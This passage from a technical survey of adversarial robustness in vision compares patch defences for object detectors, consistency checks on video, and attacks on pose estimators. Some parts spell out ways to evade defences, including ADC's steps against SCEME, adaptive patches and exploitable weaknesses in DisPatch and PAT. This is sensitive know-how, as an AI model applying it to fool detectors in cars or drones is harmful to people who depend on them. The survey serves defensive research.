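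A masking defence covers part of the image, classifies the rest, and repeats this with enough masks that every possible patch is completely covered by at least one. Suppose every masked copy of a clean image gets the correct label. If an attacker adds a patch, the copy whose mask hides the patch is unchanged and still gets the correct label. If the full patched image gets a wrong label, the two labels differ and the defence issues a warning.

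*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended this argument to images for which some masked copies get a wrong label with low confidence. For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, it reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 9.1 points to 0.1. However, the guarantee covers only the warning, and a defence that warned about every image would also satisfy it. *PatchCleanser* (2022) instead uses two rounds of masking to neutralise the patch, so the classifier can still return a label.

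### Why the argument fails for a detector

Both methods protect one label per image. A street scene may contain ten objects, and a patch can hide one of them without affecting the other nine, so a vote over the whole scene would hardly change.

A patch does not have to touch its target. Detectors use an object's surroundings to recognise it, so a patch elsewhere in the picture can make the detector miss the object. A patch can also cover a small object completely, and no defence can recover an object that the camera cannot see. Xiang and Mittal (2021) found in *DetectorGuard* that 15% of VOC objects and 44.5% of COCO objects are smaller than a 32 × 32 patch on a 416 × 416 image, although such a patch covers only 0.6% of the picture.

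A robust classifier can be run on many small windows of an image to detect objects, but its errors add up across the windows. Xiang and Mittal's set-up has 1,681 window positions per image. If the classifier mistook background for an object in 1% of them, it would report about 17 false detections in an empty scene. Certified classifiers make far more errors than that, and the best one available to Xiang and Mittal lost over 20 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet.

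### DetectorGuard: an alarm for unexplained objects

DetectorGuard therefore uses a robust classifier only to check an ordinary detector. The classifier follows a principle from Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, in *PatchGuard*: if each feature depends on only a small area of the image, a small patch can corrupt only a few features. The defence works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, on the image.
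2. Separately, compute a 48 × 48 grid of features, each from a square of 33 × 33 pixels. A 32 × 32 patch can affect at most 8 × 8 of them.
3. Slide a window over the grid and add up the evidence for each class, counting negative evidence as zero.
4. Mark every place where the evidence for some object is strong, whatever its class.
5. Erase the marks inside the detector's boxes, since those boxes explain them.
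6. If the remaining marks form a large cluster, raise an alarm and return no boxes. Otherwise, return the detector's boxes unchanged.

DetectorGuard does not raise an alarm when the detector draws a box in which the robust classifier has marked no object, because that classifier often misses real objects. This is why DetectorGuard reduces clean accuracy so little. With YOLOv4 on VOC, mAP fell from 92.9 to 92.4, and 4.0% of clean images caused false alarms.

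To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal try every permitted patch position and set all the evidence that the patch can affect to zero. A hiding attack cannot reduce the evidence any further, because evidence cannot be negative. If the marks inside the object's true box still form a cluster at every position, then under any such attack either the detector returns a box that covers at least part of the object or the alarm goes off.

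The certificate does not cover the label, how well the box fits, or false objects, which can get through because the defence accepts boxes that have no marks. Xiang and Mittal suggest also checking each box with a robust classifier, but they describe this as an empirical defence. An alarm counts as a success for the defence even though the system then returns no boxes, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the detector from working.

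With YOLOv4 and a 32 × 32 patch, DetectorGuard certified 24.6% of VOC objects when the patch was far from the object, 18.6% when it was close and 7.5% when it was on top. On COCO, the figures were 10.1%, 6.5% and 1.9%. Replacing YOLOv4 with a simulated detector that makes no errors on clean images raised the far-patch figure on VOC only to 28.6%, so the robust classifier is the main limitation.

### ObjectSeeker: masking and merging

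Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, removed the robust classifier and returned to masking. Their defence runs an ordinary detector many times and does not need to know the patch's size, shape or position:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced.
2. For each line, black out everything on one side and run the detector on the other, then swap sides. This gives 120 masked images.
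3. Run the detector on the original image as well.
4. Discard a box from a masked image if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the original image, because it is probably a duplicate.
5. Group the remaining boxes that overlap, and merge each group into one box large enough to contain them all.
6. Return the merged boxes together with the boxes from the original image.

If a line misses the patch, one of its two masks hides the patch completely, so the attacker has no influence on what the detector finds in that copy. The remaining danger is that the attacker creates a box in the original image that causes step 4 to discard a good one. Let g be the true box, m a box found in a copy without the patch, and b the box that causes m to be discarded. Then b covers more than 60% of m, and at most the part of m outside g can be wasted. The share of the object that b covers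 is therefore more than

(0.6 · |m| − |m outside g|) / |g|

where |·| is area. If m covers 60% of the object and nothing else, b must cover more than 36% of the object. Merging can only enlarge a box, so this minimum also holds for the final output.

The main results require only that a box with the correct label overlap some part of the object. Boxes are not penalised for being too large, so one box labelled "person" that filled the whole picture would satisfy the certificate for every person in it, although it would fail an ordinary IoU test for most of them. A variant for distant patches does guarantee an IoU of 0.5, and it certified about 50% of VOC objects and 40% of COCO objects.

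The table compares the two defences using the YOLOR detector and a square patch that covers 1% of the image. It shows certified recall, the share of all labelled objects with a certificate. At the settings used, the detectors find 80% of VOC objects and 60% of COCO objects in clean images.

| Defence | VOC: far | VOC: close | VOC: on top | COCO: far | COCO: close | COCO: on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
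| DetectorGuard | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, any label | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| ObjectSeeker, correct label | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

DetectorGuard's figures are higher here than in its own paper because the detector, the patch size and the definitions of "far" and "close" all differ. ObjectSeeker certifies many more objects than DetectorGuard in every column, and its clean mAP is about one point below that of the undefended detector.

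For person detection, the columns for patches on top of the object matter most. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list eleven physical attacks on person detectors that use ordinary cameras, and eight of them are printed on clothing. Against a patch on top of the object, ObjectSeeker certifies fewer than a quarter of the VOC objects that the detector normally finds.

ObjectSeeker does not certify against false objects, and it may add some because it keeps any unmatched box from any masked copy, including copies that still show the patch. Its standard version assumes a single patch. To handle two patches, Xiang and colleagues combined masks in pairs and obtained 51.7%, 24.6% and 5.1% for two half-size patches on VOC. But they checked only 200 images and one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, so these figures are estimates, not complete proofs.

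The standard version needs 121 detector passes per image. It took 40 milliseconds per VOC image (25 frames per second) with eight graphics cards and further optimisation. DetectorGuard only doubles the computation and certifies more objects when the limit is below about 20 passes.

### Finding the patch and removing it

Empirical defences give no guarantee but usually take fewer passes. Most of them try to locate the patch and erase it before the detector runs. Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, described an early version that works with different pretrained detectors. Later methods look for different clues:

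- SAC uses a segmentation network trained to recognise patches, then completes the shape it finds and removes it.
- Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict, and fills them in with an autoencoder.
- Zmask looks for features inside the network that are abnormally strong.
- PAD looks for regions that differ from their surroundings in content and image quality, using a large general-purpose segmentation model called SAM to find their outlines.

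The original evaluations of patch defences used different patches, sizes and positions. Zheng, Sun and colleagues therefore tested 11 defences under common conditions, with 13 attacks and 11 detectors, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). They built 94 types of patch and applied them to photographs of people to make 94,000 images. They measured average precision for people, attack success rate, processing time, and the overlap between the real patch and the area the defence removes.

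The table shows average precision at an IoU of 0.5 under attacks that hide people from the detector. NutNet uses an autoencoder to find parts of an image that do not look like normal image data, and DIFFender uses a diffusion model. The last column gives the lowest score across all combinations of detector and attack.

| Defence | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
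| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 |

All six defences help on average, but an attacker can choose the patch that works best. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image. A defence's accuracy in locating patches was a poor predictor of how well it protected the detector. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose accuracy was only average.

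Natural-looking patches, such as pictures of animals, were harder to remove. SAC changed average precision by less than 0.2 points against two such attacks. But these patches were weaker, and undefended detectors still had an average precision of 71 to 73 against them.

Zheng and colleagues also tested two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, against one of the attacks, using a YOLOv3 detector and a single patch. They scored 68.5 and 69.2, while PAD scored 86.6 and NutNet 87.4. The certified methods offer guarantees but scored lower against this known attack. DetectorGuard's score should be interpreted with caution because the method cannot restore a missing box and the result depends on how the evaluation counts alarms.

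### What happens when the patch adapts

The scores in the table come from patches built against the detector alone. Zheng and colleagues also tested patches built against both the detector and the defences. These patches easily bypassed SAC, but PAD was largely unaffected. NutNet, the best defence against the detector-only patches, was easier to bypass than DIFFender.

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to the complexity of SAM, which makes the attack's gradients hard to optimise. They attribute DIFFender's resistance to the randomness of diffusion. Both explanations describe gradient masking, so PAD's result shows only that this adaptive attack failed and does not establish that PAD is hard to fool.

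Their explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more encouraging. High entropy and abnormally strong features seem to be part of what makes a patch work, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch. But these two defences had some of the lowest scores against ordinary patches, so they may protect less than the alternatives even if they lose little when the attacker adapts.

### DisPatch: regenerating the image

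Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, tried to avoid a weakness of removal, which is that the defence may erase part of a real object. Their method, DisPatch, replaces suspicious areas with newly generated content:

1. Divide the image into a checkerboard of 32 × 32 cells.
2. Hide the white cells and have a diffusion model fill them in from the black ones. Then do the reverse, and combine the two results into a fully regenerated image.
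3. Measure how much each pixel has changed, and smooth the result.
4. Sort the pixels into two groups, those that changed a lot and those that changed little.
5. Replace only the first group with the regenerated pixels.

DisPatch's diffusion model was trained on ordinary pictures, so it tends to replace a patch with something more ordinary. The defence takes 0.32 seconds per image. Across three detectors and three hiding attacks on photographs of people, DisPatch raised mAP from 68.6 to 89.3, compared with 87.2 for PAD and 81.2 for NutNet. ObjectSeeker scored 49.7, worse than no defence, because most images contained several patches and its certificate assumes only one. These scores are not comparable with those from Zheng and colleagues, whose attacks were much stronger and left undefended detectors with an average of 30.7.

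DisPatch also works against patches that create false objects, which neither DetectorGuard nor ObjectSeeker certifies against. On 873 photographs of printed patches, it reduced the success rate of such attacks from 42.4% to 24.8%, where an attack succeeded if the detector reported any false object. NutNet reduced the rate to 25.0%.

For the adaptive test, Ma and colleagues trained patches both to fool the detector and to change as little as possible during regeneration. A weight α sets the importance of the second goal. The table shows mAP for YOLOv3.

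| Patch | Defence | α = 0 (not adaptive) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 49.8 | 76.1 | 80.2 | 85.7 |
| Ordinary | DisPatch | 90.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| Natural-looking | None | 70.7 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| Natural-looking | DisPatch | 84.0 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that DisPatch is robust because the adaptive attack's two goals conflict. The gradients for those goals did point in largely opposite directions throughout training. But every adaptive patch damaged the defended detector less than the ordinary patch did, which suggests that the attack was weak, as with VideoPure.

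The second goal is also stricter than the attacker needs. The patch may change during regeneration as long as the detector still fails on the final image. An attack could optimise for that failure directly, averaging over the diffusion model's randomness. An attacker might also exploit step 4, which always sorts pixels into two groups. If a decoy elsewhere in the picture changes even more than the patch, the patch could end up in the group that DisPatch leaves alone. The reported tests include neither attack.

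### Training detectors on patches

Adversarial training can use patches as well as small perturbations, by pasting the patches into the training images. Adyolo, a 2021 method, teaches a YOLO detector to recognise patches and alternates between improving the patch and improving the detector. In an evaluation by Zheng and colleagues, it raised average precision across the benchmark from 30.7 to 63.1, with a lowest score of 26.6.

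Adyolo's protection did not extend well to unfamiliar patches. It scored only 18.3 and 8.2 against two attacks designed for clothing. Zheng and colleagues then retrained it on part of their own dataset, which excluded both attacks, and the scores rose to 22.4 and 37.5. SAC's scores rose more with the same data, from 4.2 to 71.3 and from 34.3 to 64.5. The variety of patches in training matters, but Zheng and colleagues did not adapt the test images to the retrained defences, so the gains are weak evidence of how well these defences would withstand an attacker who targets them.

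### Moving patches and single frames

Neither DetectorGuard nor ObjectSeeker was tested on video. Both papers suggest processing only some frames to save time. If a defence checked every tenth frame, a tracker hijacking attack that needs two or three frames could fit between checks.

Two of the evaluations used recordings of printed patches but scored each frame separately. Zheng and colleagues used a phone to capture 540 frames of 30 patches at different distances, angles and light levels. Defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where average precision was 30–50% lower than at other angles. PAD was no longer the best defence, because it often misidentified people as patches and removed them.

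Ma and colleagues attached a printed patch 12 inches square to a person and selected 600 frames from several videos. An attack counted as successful if no well-placed box had a confidence above 0.9. Indoors, the patch hid the person from YOLOv3 in 99% of frames without a defence, 39% with PAD and 20% with DisPatch.

These tests show that some protection survives printing, changing light and a real camera, but they do not measure how long a person stays hidden. Failures may occur in long runs, because the same patch appears in every frame and the angle that defeats a defence may last for seconds. At a 20% failure rate, the detector misses the person in 60 frames of a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second. If those frames are consecutive, the tracker loses the person, since the tracker in the hijacking experiments deleted an object after 60 missed frames in a row. If failures were independent,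 a run that long would practically never occur.

DetectorGuard's false alarm rate of 4.0% on clean VOC images would mean more than one false alarm per second on average in video at 30 frames per second, although the alarms would probably come in bursts across neighbouring frames.

A certificate holds for a moving patch in each frame where its conditions are met, regardless of how the attacker designed the patch. But the conditions change as the patch moves, and a patch on a shirt is always on top of its target, where certified recall is lowest. ObjectSeeker's certificate also allows the box to touch a different part of the person in each frame, so it protects a tracker no better than the smoothing certificates do.

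## Detecting attacks by checking consistency across frames and tasks

Neighbouring video frames show almost the same scene, so a model's outputs for them should be similar. Detectors and pose estimators also return several linked outputs, which should be consistent with each other and with other models' outputs for the same image. Consistency checks compare these outputs and raise an alarm when they disagree. Unlike most defences, these checks are more useful outside image classification, because a single image with one label leaves little to compare.

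### How AdvIT checks a frame against its predecessors

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, introduced one of the first methods of this kind. For each frame, it does the following:

1. Estimate the optical flow between an earlier frame and the current one.
2. Add a little random noise to the flow, then use it to move the earlier frame's pixels to where they should be now. The result is a pseudo frame, a prediction of the current frame.
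3. Do the same for up to five earlier frames.
4. Run the model on the real frame and on each pseudo frame.
5. Measure how well the outputs agree, and flag the frame if the agreement is too low.

An attacker normally fits a perturbation to exact pixel positions in one frame. The pseudo frame takes its pixels from a different frame and shifts them slightly, so the perturbation is absent or scrambled.

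Xiao and colleagues tested semantic segmentation (which labels every pixel), pose estimation, object detection and action recognition, and reported detection rates above 95%. The table gives the AUC for three of these tasks as the attacker's budget grows, with budgets in levels on the 0 to 255 scale. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Task | Budget 2, one earlier frame | Budget 16, one earlier frame | Budget 32, one earlier frame | Budget 32, five earlier frames |
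|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pose estimation | 98.4 | 97.9 | 96.3 | 96.7 |
| Object detection | 98.3 | 88.3 | 83.5 | 95.2 |

For action recognition, a later paper lists AdvIT's AUC as 97% against an attack on a few frames. The check takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. Live video at 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 0.033 seconds, so only the fastest version can keep up.

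In the adaptive test, the attacker looked for a perturbation that fooled the model on both the real frame and the pseudo frames, averaging over 30 draws of the random noise. The detection rate stayed almost the same. But under the objective Xiao and colleagues give, the attacker optimises only the change to the current frame, which can affect a pseudo frame only by distorting the optical flow. An attacker who controls the whole video could also alter the earlier frames with a perturbation that follows the moving objects, and the flow would then carry that perturbation into the pseudo frame. The attacker could also target the flow network directly, since *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) extended patch attacks to such networks.

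### What disagreement means for labels, boxes and skeletons

A classifier gives every label a probability, so a check can compare two lists of probabilities. For action recognition, AdvIT does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, calculated in both directions.

Two lists of boxes may differ in length and order, so the check has to match the boxes first. For each box in the pseudo frame, AdvIT finds the largest IoU with any box in the real frame, whatever its class, and averages these values. In a scene with ten well-separated objects whose boxes otherwise match perfectly, an attack that hides one object lowers the score only from 1.0 to 0.9. An attack that adds a hundred false boxes or changes every label leaves the score at 1.0. AdvIT still detected DAG, an attack on labels, with an AUC of 97% or more, presumably because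 DAG also disturbs the boxes. An attack that left the boxes in place would go undetected. Tracker hijacking, which shifts a box slightly for a few frames, would also leave the IoU fairly high.

Skeletons are easier to match because each keypoint is labelled, so the left wrist in one frame can be compared with the left wrist in the next. The natural measure is the distance between matching points relative to the person's size, as in OKS. Averaging also hides local errors here. If an attack moves one of 17 keypoints far away and leaves the rest unchanged, the average similarity falls only to 0.94.

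The threshold also has to allow for inconsistency in ordinary video. Shankar and colleagues found that models' predictions often change between neighbouring, unattacked frames.

### Simpler checks on neighbouring frames

In *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, Xiaojun Jia, Wei and Cao (2019) detect attacks without optical flow. They classify each frame separately and count the frames whose label differs from those of both neighbours. If such frames make up less than 17.5% of the video, they treat it as clean. From 17.5% to 30%, they assume an attack on a few frames, and above 30%, an attack on all of them.

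At the first threshold, the check caught 88% of attacked videos, but only 68% of its alarms were correct. With equal numbers of clean and attacked videos, that would mean flagging about 41% of the clean ones. The check is also easy to evade, because neighbouring frames that share the same wrong label don't count as exceptions, and a video with the same wrong label throughout has none.

Thakur and Li (2021), in *PAT*, look at the pixels instead of the model's outputs. They subtract each frame from the average of its two neighbours:

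(xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₊₁)/2 − xₜ

This removes most of the static background, which makes a perturbation easier to see. A small network then learns to separate clean results from results with added Gaussian noise, so training requires no real attacks. On UCF101, PAT reached an AUC of 97.6% against an attack on a few frames and 94.1% against an attack on every frame. On Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, it detected 80.7% of the videos with a few attacked frames.

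A weakness of the formula is that it cancels any fixed pattern added to the whole clip, so the pattern never reaches the network. If the attacker adds the same δ to three consecutive frames, its contribution is (δ + δ)/2 − δ = 0. For the first and last frames, PAT uses the single neighbour in place of the average, and the contribution is δ − δ = 0. The two attacks in the evaluation did not exploit this weakness.

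### Attacks that stay consistent over time

A later test confirmed that AdvIT struggles to detect attacks that are consistent between frames. *StyleFool* (2022) introduced an attack that changes the colours and textures of a whole video to match another image, keeps the change consistent between frames, and then adds a small perturbation. In tests on two video classifiers, AdvIT detected three earlier attacks with an AUC of 92–99%, but its AUC against StyleFool was only 52–58%, which is close to guessing.

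StyleFool's smooth style change was enough to evade AdvIT without being optimised against it. The change is much larger than a norm budget of 8/255 allows, so the result does not show that AdvIT fails against small perturbations. Viewers still rated the attacked videos nearly as natural as the originals, with 51% of ratings positive for naturalness compared with 57%.

A patch that stays in view raises a similar problem. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) proposed ADAV, a defence for self-driving cars that compares a YOLOv5 detector's output on the current frame with its output half a second earlier. The mean squared difference averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) between two clean frames and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when only the later frame contained a patch, so the two groups are fairly well separated.

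On 200 driving videos, half of them with a patch, ADAV detected 95% of frames with large patches, but 17% of its alarms in that test were false. It detected only 52% of frames with smaller patches, which do less damage.

ADAV relies on the first half-second of video being clean. If a patch is already in view and hiding objects, the outputs for the two frames being compared are similarly wrong, and the difference between them stays small. The same can happen when a car approaches a patch on a distant sign. The patch is small at first, and any frame in which ADAV misses it is treated as a clean reference for later frames. In Mu's test videos, the patch always appeared suddenly, between one and ten seconds after the start. Once ADAV has detected a patch, it stores the output from the repaired frame, so it can keep detecting the patch as long as the repairs work. Mu argues that even changing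 patches have to pass the consistency check, but reports no adaptive attack.

### Checking whether an object moves like its label

A check can also use a longer history, as PercepGuard does in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023). It predicts an object's class from the recent positions and sizes of its box, and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label. It detected 96% of real-world patch attacks on average. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) developed VOGUES, which also examines body parts with a pose estimator. They found that adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on trackers.

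*FlyTrap* (2025) tested both against an attack on drones that follow a person. The person opens an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the tracker draw too small a box. The drone then moves closer, as if the person were far away. In the adapted version, the attacker also optimises the pattern to keep the box's movement and the person's pose plausible. The table shows how often each defence raised an alarm.

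| Defence | No umbrella | Plain umbrella | Attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not given | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard missed nearly all the adapted attacks. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it did so more often for a harmless umbrella. The VOGUES result is less certain because FlyTrap trained its own pose-checking model, since the original was not public, and modified the method to follow a single object. Adapting the pattern reduced the attack's success by less than 11 points on each of the four trackers.

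The underlying problem, as Reifschneider (2026) points out in *When appearance and motion disagree*, is that PercepGuard gets both the label and the motion from the same camera. To identify hostile boats disguised as ordinary ones, Reifschneider takes the motion from radar instead, so the attacker has to change how the boat actually moves. A check on how fast the boat was closing in flagged 94–95% of simulated direct approaches at 15–20 knots by boats that the camera had labelled recreational. That check and a check on speed together also flagged 12.3% of genuine recreational traffic. These tests used recorded position reports in place of radar, so they do not include radar errors.

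### Comparing two tasks on one image

Consistency checks do not need video if two models examine the same image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared object detection with instance segmentation, which outlines each object. A box and an outline agree if they have the same label and their IoU is high enough, for example above 0.5. If the detector finds N_det objects, the segmentation model finds N_seg, and M of them agree, the consistency score is

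C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

which is a simpler way to write the harmonic mean in the paper. Unlike AdvIT's measure for boxes, this score falls when an attack changes labels or adds objects to one output.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images from the BDD100K dataset. They attacked one model at a time with 40 steps of PGD at 16/255. Every pair detected the attacks with an AUC above 85%, and the best reached 99.9%.

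Surprisingly, the pairs of models that worked best for detecting attacks had similar designs and backbones. An attack on one model also disrupted the other, but in a different way. For example, one might detect dozens of non-existent motorcycles where the other detected only a few. The outputs of similar models also match more closely on clean images, which makes differences easier to notice. When the models were dissimilar, the attack often left the second model closer to normal, and the two outputs overlapped more.

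An adaptive attacker has to fool both models and make their errors match. Chen and colleagues built such an attack by adding a term that rewards similar candidate boxes before NMS. These are the results for one pair:

| Attack | Detection mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On detection only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On segmentation only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
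| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack raised the score, but not to its normal level. The AUC was still 95% when almost all the weight was on agreement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's objective could be improved.

The attack also does far more damage than an attacker may need. If an image has ten objects and an attack hides one pedestrian from only the detector, the score is 2 × 9 / (9 + 10) = 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. If it hides the pedestrian from both models, their outputs match exactly and the score is 1.0. Chen and colleagues report that their method also caught a physical patch that made a model miss traffic signs, but their main results come from attacks on whole scenes. A score for each object would be harder to evade, but it could not reveal an object that both models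 missed.

### How ADC evades a context check

Attacks on single objects have defeated another kind of consistency check. SCEME, a 2020 method, checks whether an object fits its surroundings. If an attacker makes a stop sign at a junction look like a speed limit sign to the detector, the new label may not suit the scene. SCEME takes features that describe how each region relates to the rest of the image and passes them to an autoencoder trained on the predicted class. It raises an alarm if the autoencoder reconstructs them badly. Its AUC was over 95% against various attacks.

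Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, showed how to evade it:

1. Perturb the image until the detector gives the wrong answer.
2. Work out how the context features would have to change for the autoencoder to accept them.
3. Perturb the image further to produce those features while keeping the wrong answer.

The table shows how often an attack with a budget of 10 levels both fooled the detector and avoided an alarm. Yin and colleagues set the threshold so that SCEME flagged 10% of clean images.

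| Attacker's goal | VOC, ordinary attack | VOC, ADC | COCO, ordinary attack | COCO, ADC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a label | 19% | 80% | 11% | 73% |
| Hide an object | 30% | 86% | 11% | 69% |
| Add a false object | 39% | 66% | 15% | 57% |

ADC sometimes also changed what the detector reported around the target object to fit the false label. For example, when it made the detector label a car as a television, the detector also reported a table in the car park. Images with more objects were harder to attack, probably because the attack had to keep more relationships between objects plausible.

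Keeping the context check's weights secret hardly helped. Yin and colleagues trained their own copy of the system on different images and used that copy to build the attacks. On VOC, 87–96% of the attacks that fooled the real detector also passed its context check.

ADC is direct evidence only against SCEME, but the method of Chen and colleagues has not yet been tested against an attack matched to it as closely. ADC succeeded by optimising against the features that SCEME's check uses, whereas the adaptive attack of Chen and colleagues rewarded similarity between candidate boxes, which is only a proxy for their score.

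### What happens after the alarm

A consistency check can warn that a car's camera image is unreliable, but it can't locate the pedestrians. Chen and colleagues compared their check with RobustDet, a detector designed to recognise attacks and adjust its filters. By their measure, the check detected 99.9% of attacks and a Faster R-CNN version of RobustDet handled 19%. These figures measure different things, because RobustDet counts as successful only if it returns the right boxes. Under attack, RobustDet's mAP was only 6.2, but the ordinary detector used with the check had an mAP of 0.18.

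The second model may not help much either. In the pair used for that comparison, the attack on the detector also cut the segmentation model's mAP from 19.8 to 1.5. The same attack cut the mAP of a segmentation model with a different backbone from 21.0 to 9.4. Recovery can therefore be worst with the pairs that detect attacks best.

ADAV attempts a repair by calculating which pixels contributed most to the difference between the two frames and covering them, much as patch-removal defences do. This raised the detector's mAP on attacked videos from 0.22 to 0.36, but lowered it on clean videos from 0.46 to 0.44. ADAV processed 56 clean or 20 attacked frames per second on the graphics card used in the test. *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (2022) describes a way to repair perturbed videos by adjusting the input until the optical flow again predicts one frame from another,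 which also corrects some of the wrong labels. This method has little inconsistency to correct if the perturbation already moves consistently with the scene.

Jia, Wei and Cao chose the repair to suit the type of attack. When their check indicated that only a few frames were affected, they rebuilt those frames from matching patches in neighbouring ones. Accuracy under such an attack rose from 31% to 64%, and accuracy on clean videos fell only from 78% to 76%. When every frame was attacked, there were no clean patches to copy, so this repair left accuracy at 59%. For those videos they compressed and reconstructed each frame separately, which raised accuracy to 73% but lowered it on clean videos from 89% to 81%.

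Lo and Patel then tested the whole system on 500 clean videos and 1,000 attacked ones. Overall accuracy rose from 26% to 48%. All the attacked videos had fooled the undefended classifier, so the original 26% came entirely from clean videos. The system therefore corrected roughly a third of the attacked videos, or slightly more if it made new mistakes on clean ones. Compressing and reconstructing every video, with no detection step, gave 44%. The attacks were not designed to evade the defence, and Lo and Patel describe the evaluation as black-box only.

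## Pose estimation: attacks, robust training and verification

Most research on the robustness of pose estimators is about attacks. AdvIT's consistency check reliably flagged attacked frames in its own tests, but flagging a frame does not recover the skeleton, and there is little evidence on defences that could recover it. How hard a model is to attack depends partly on how it turns an image into coordinates.

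### How a model places a keypoint

Most pose estimators produce a heatmap for each keypoint, which scores how likely the keypoint is to be at each position in the picture. The training target is a map with a smooth bump at the true position, and the loss is the squared difference between the two maps, summed over all positions. The model returns the position with the highest score. A regression model instead outputs the two coordinates directly, and its loss measures how far they are from the correct ones.

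In a regression model, any change in the output moves the keypoint, possibly outside the picture. In a heatmap model, the attacker has to make another position score higher than the true one. Suppose the heatmap for the left wrist is 0.9 at the left wrist and 0.1 at the right wrist. An attack that changes these scores to 0.6 and 0.5 closes most of the gap but does not move the keypoint. A slightly larger change makes it jump to the right wrist.

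Some heatmap models return a weighted average of all positions instead of the peak, which removes this threshold. If an attack shifts 20% of the weight to a spot 100 pixels away, the keypoint moves 20 pixels.

*Body Shape Privacy in Images* (2019) describes attacks that lower a real peak or raise a false one. Swapping two keypoints also requires false peaks. Attacks confined to part of the image changed the peaks faster than whole-image attacks, which left visible marks and needed more than twice as much total change to succeed (mean squared error of 0.035 versus 0.015).

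### Why ten attack steps are too few

Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) attacked six single-person models in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*. DeepPose was a regression model, and the other five used heatmaps. The heatmap models included two sizes of Stacked Hourglass, which refines its heatmaps in stages, and DLCM, which also learns how body parts fit together. The images came from COCO and from MPII, a dataset of people in everyday activities. The attacks took 1, 10, 20 or 100 steps, with budgets from 0.25 to 32 levels per pixel value.

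Single-step attacks were surprisingly weak. At a budget of 8, the least affected model kept about 75% of its clean PCKh score after one step and 20% after ten. After 100 steps, every model had lost more than 95% of its clean score. Ten steps should be enough at this budget according to a rule of thumb from earlier work on classifiers, so an evaluator who copied a classifier attack would have overestimated these models' robustness.

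With 100 steps, the attacker could also choose which pose the model predicted. Shah and colleagues picked target poses that shared no correct keypoints with the real pose, and the models placed about 90% of the keypoints in their target positions.

The predicted positions of some joints were much easier to shift than others. Under an untargeted attack, the models kept an average of 35% of their accuracy on the neck, 12% on wrists and 3% on hips. The training images are crops in which the head is usually in a similar place, which may be why it is hard to make the models predict it elsewhere.

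### Do heatmaps resist attacks or only slow them down?

Under a ten-step attack with a budget of 8, DeepPose kept 6.8% of its score. A heatmap model with the same type of backbone kept 17.3%, even though it lacked the ImageNet pretraining that DeepPose had. DLCM kept 21.6%. Shah and colleagues conclude that heatmap models are significantly more robust.

However, their 100-step attack left every model with less than 5%, so the ten-step ranking mainly shows how quickly the attack works on each model. The attack's objective also suits regression models better than heatmap models. Raising a regression model's loss moves the keypoint away from its true position, whereas an attacker can raise a heatmap model's loss without moving the peak, by flattening the correct bump or adding low ones elsewhere. Shah and colleagues point out that the heatmap loss is less closely related to PCKh. An attack on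 the gap between the heatmap's value at the true position and its highest value elsewhere might need fewer steps.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they attacked the heatmaps from both stages of the smaller Stacked Hourglass instead of only the last, the share of keypoints that reached the target pose rose from 66.3% to 80.5%, and the model did worse than DeepPose. Heatmaps do not guarantee an advantage even under the simpler attack. Chained Predictions, a heatmap model that uses each keypoint to help find the next, was one of the easiest to fool.

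Heatmaps therefore slow an attack down, but these results do not show that they protect against an attacker who takes the extra time. Regression looks fragile. Shah and colleagues attacked only the part of a 3D pose model that predicts depth by regression. After ten steps, the average joint error rose from 60 to 360, about the same as for a network with random weights.

### Images with several people

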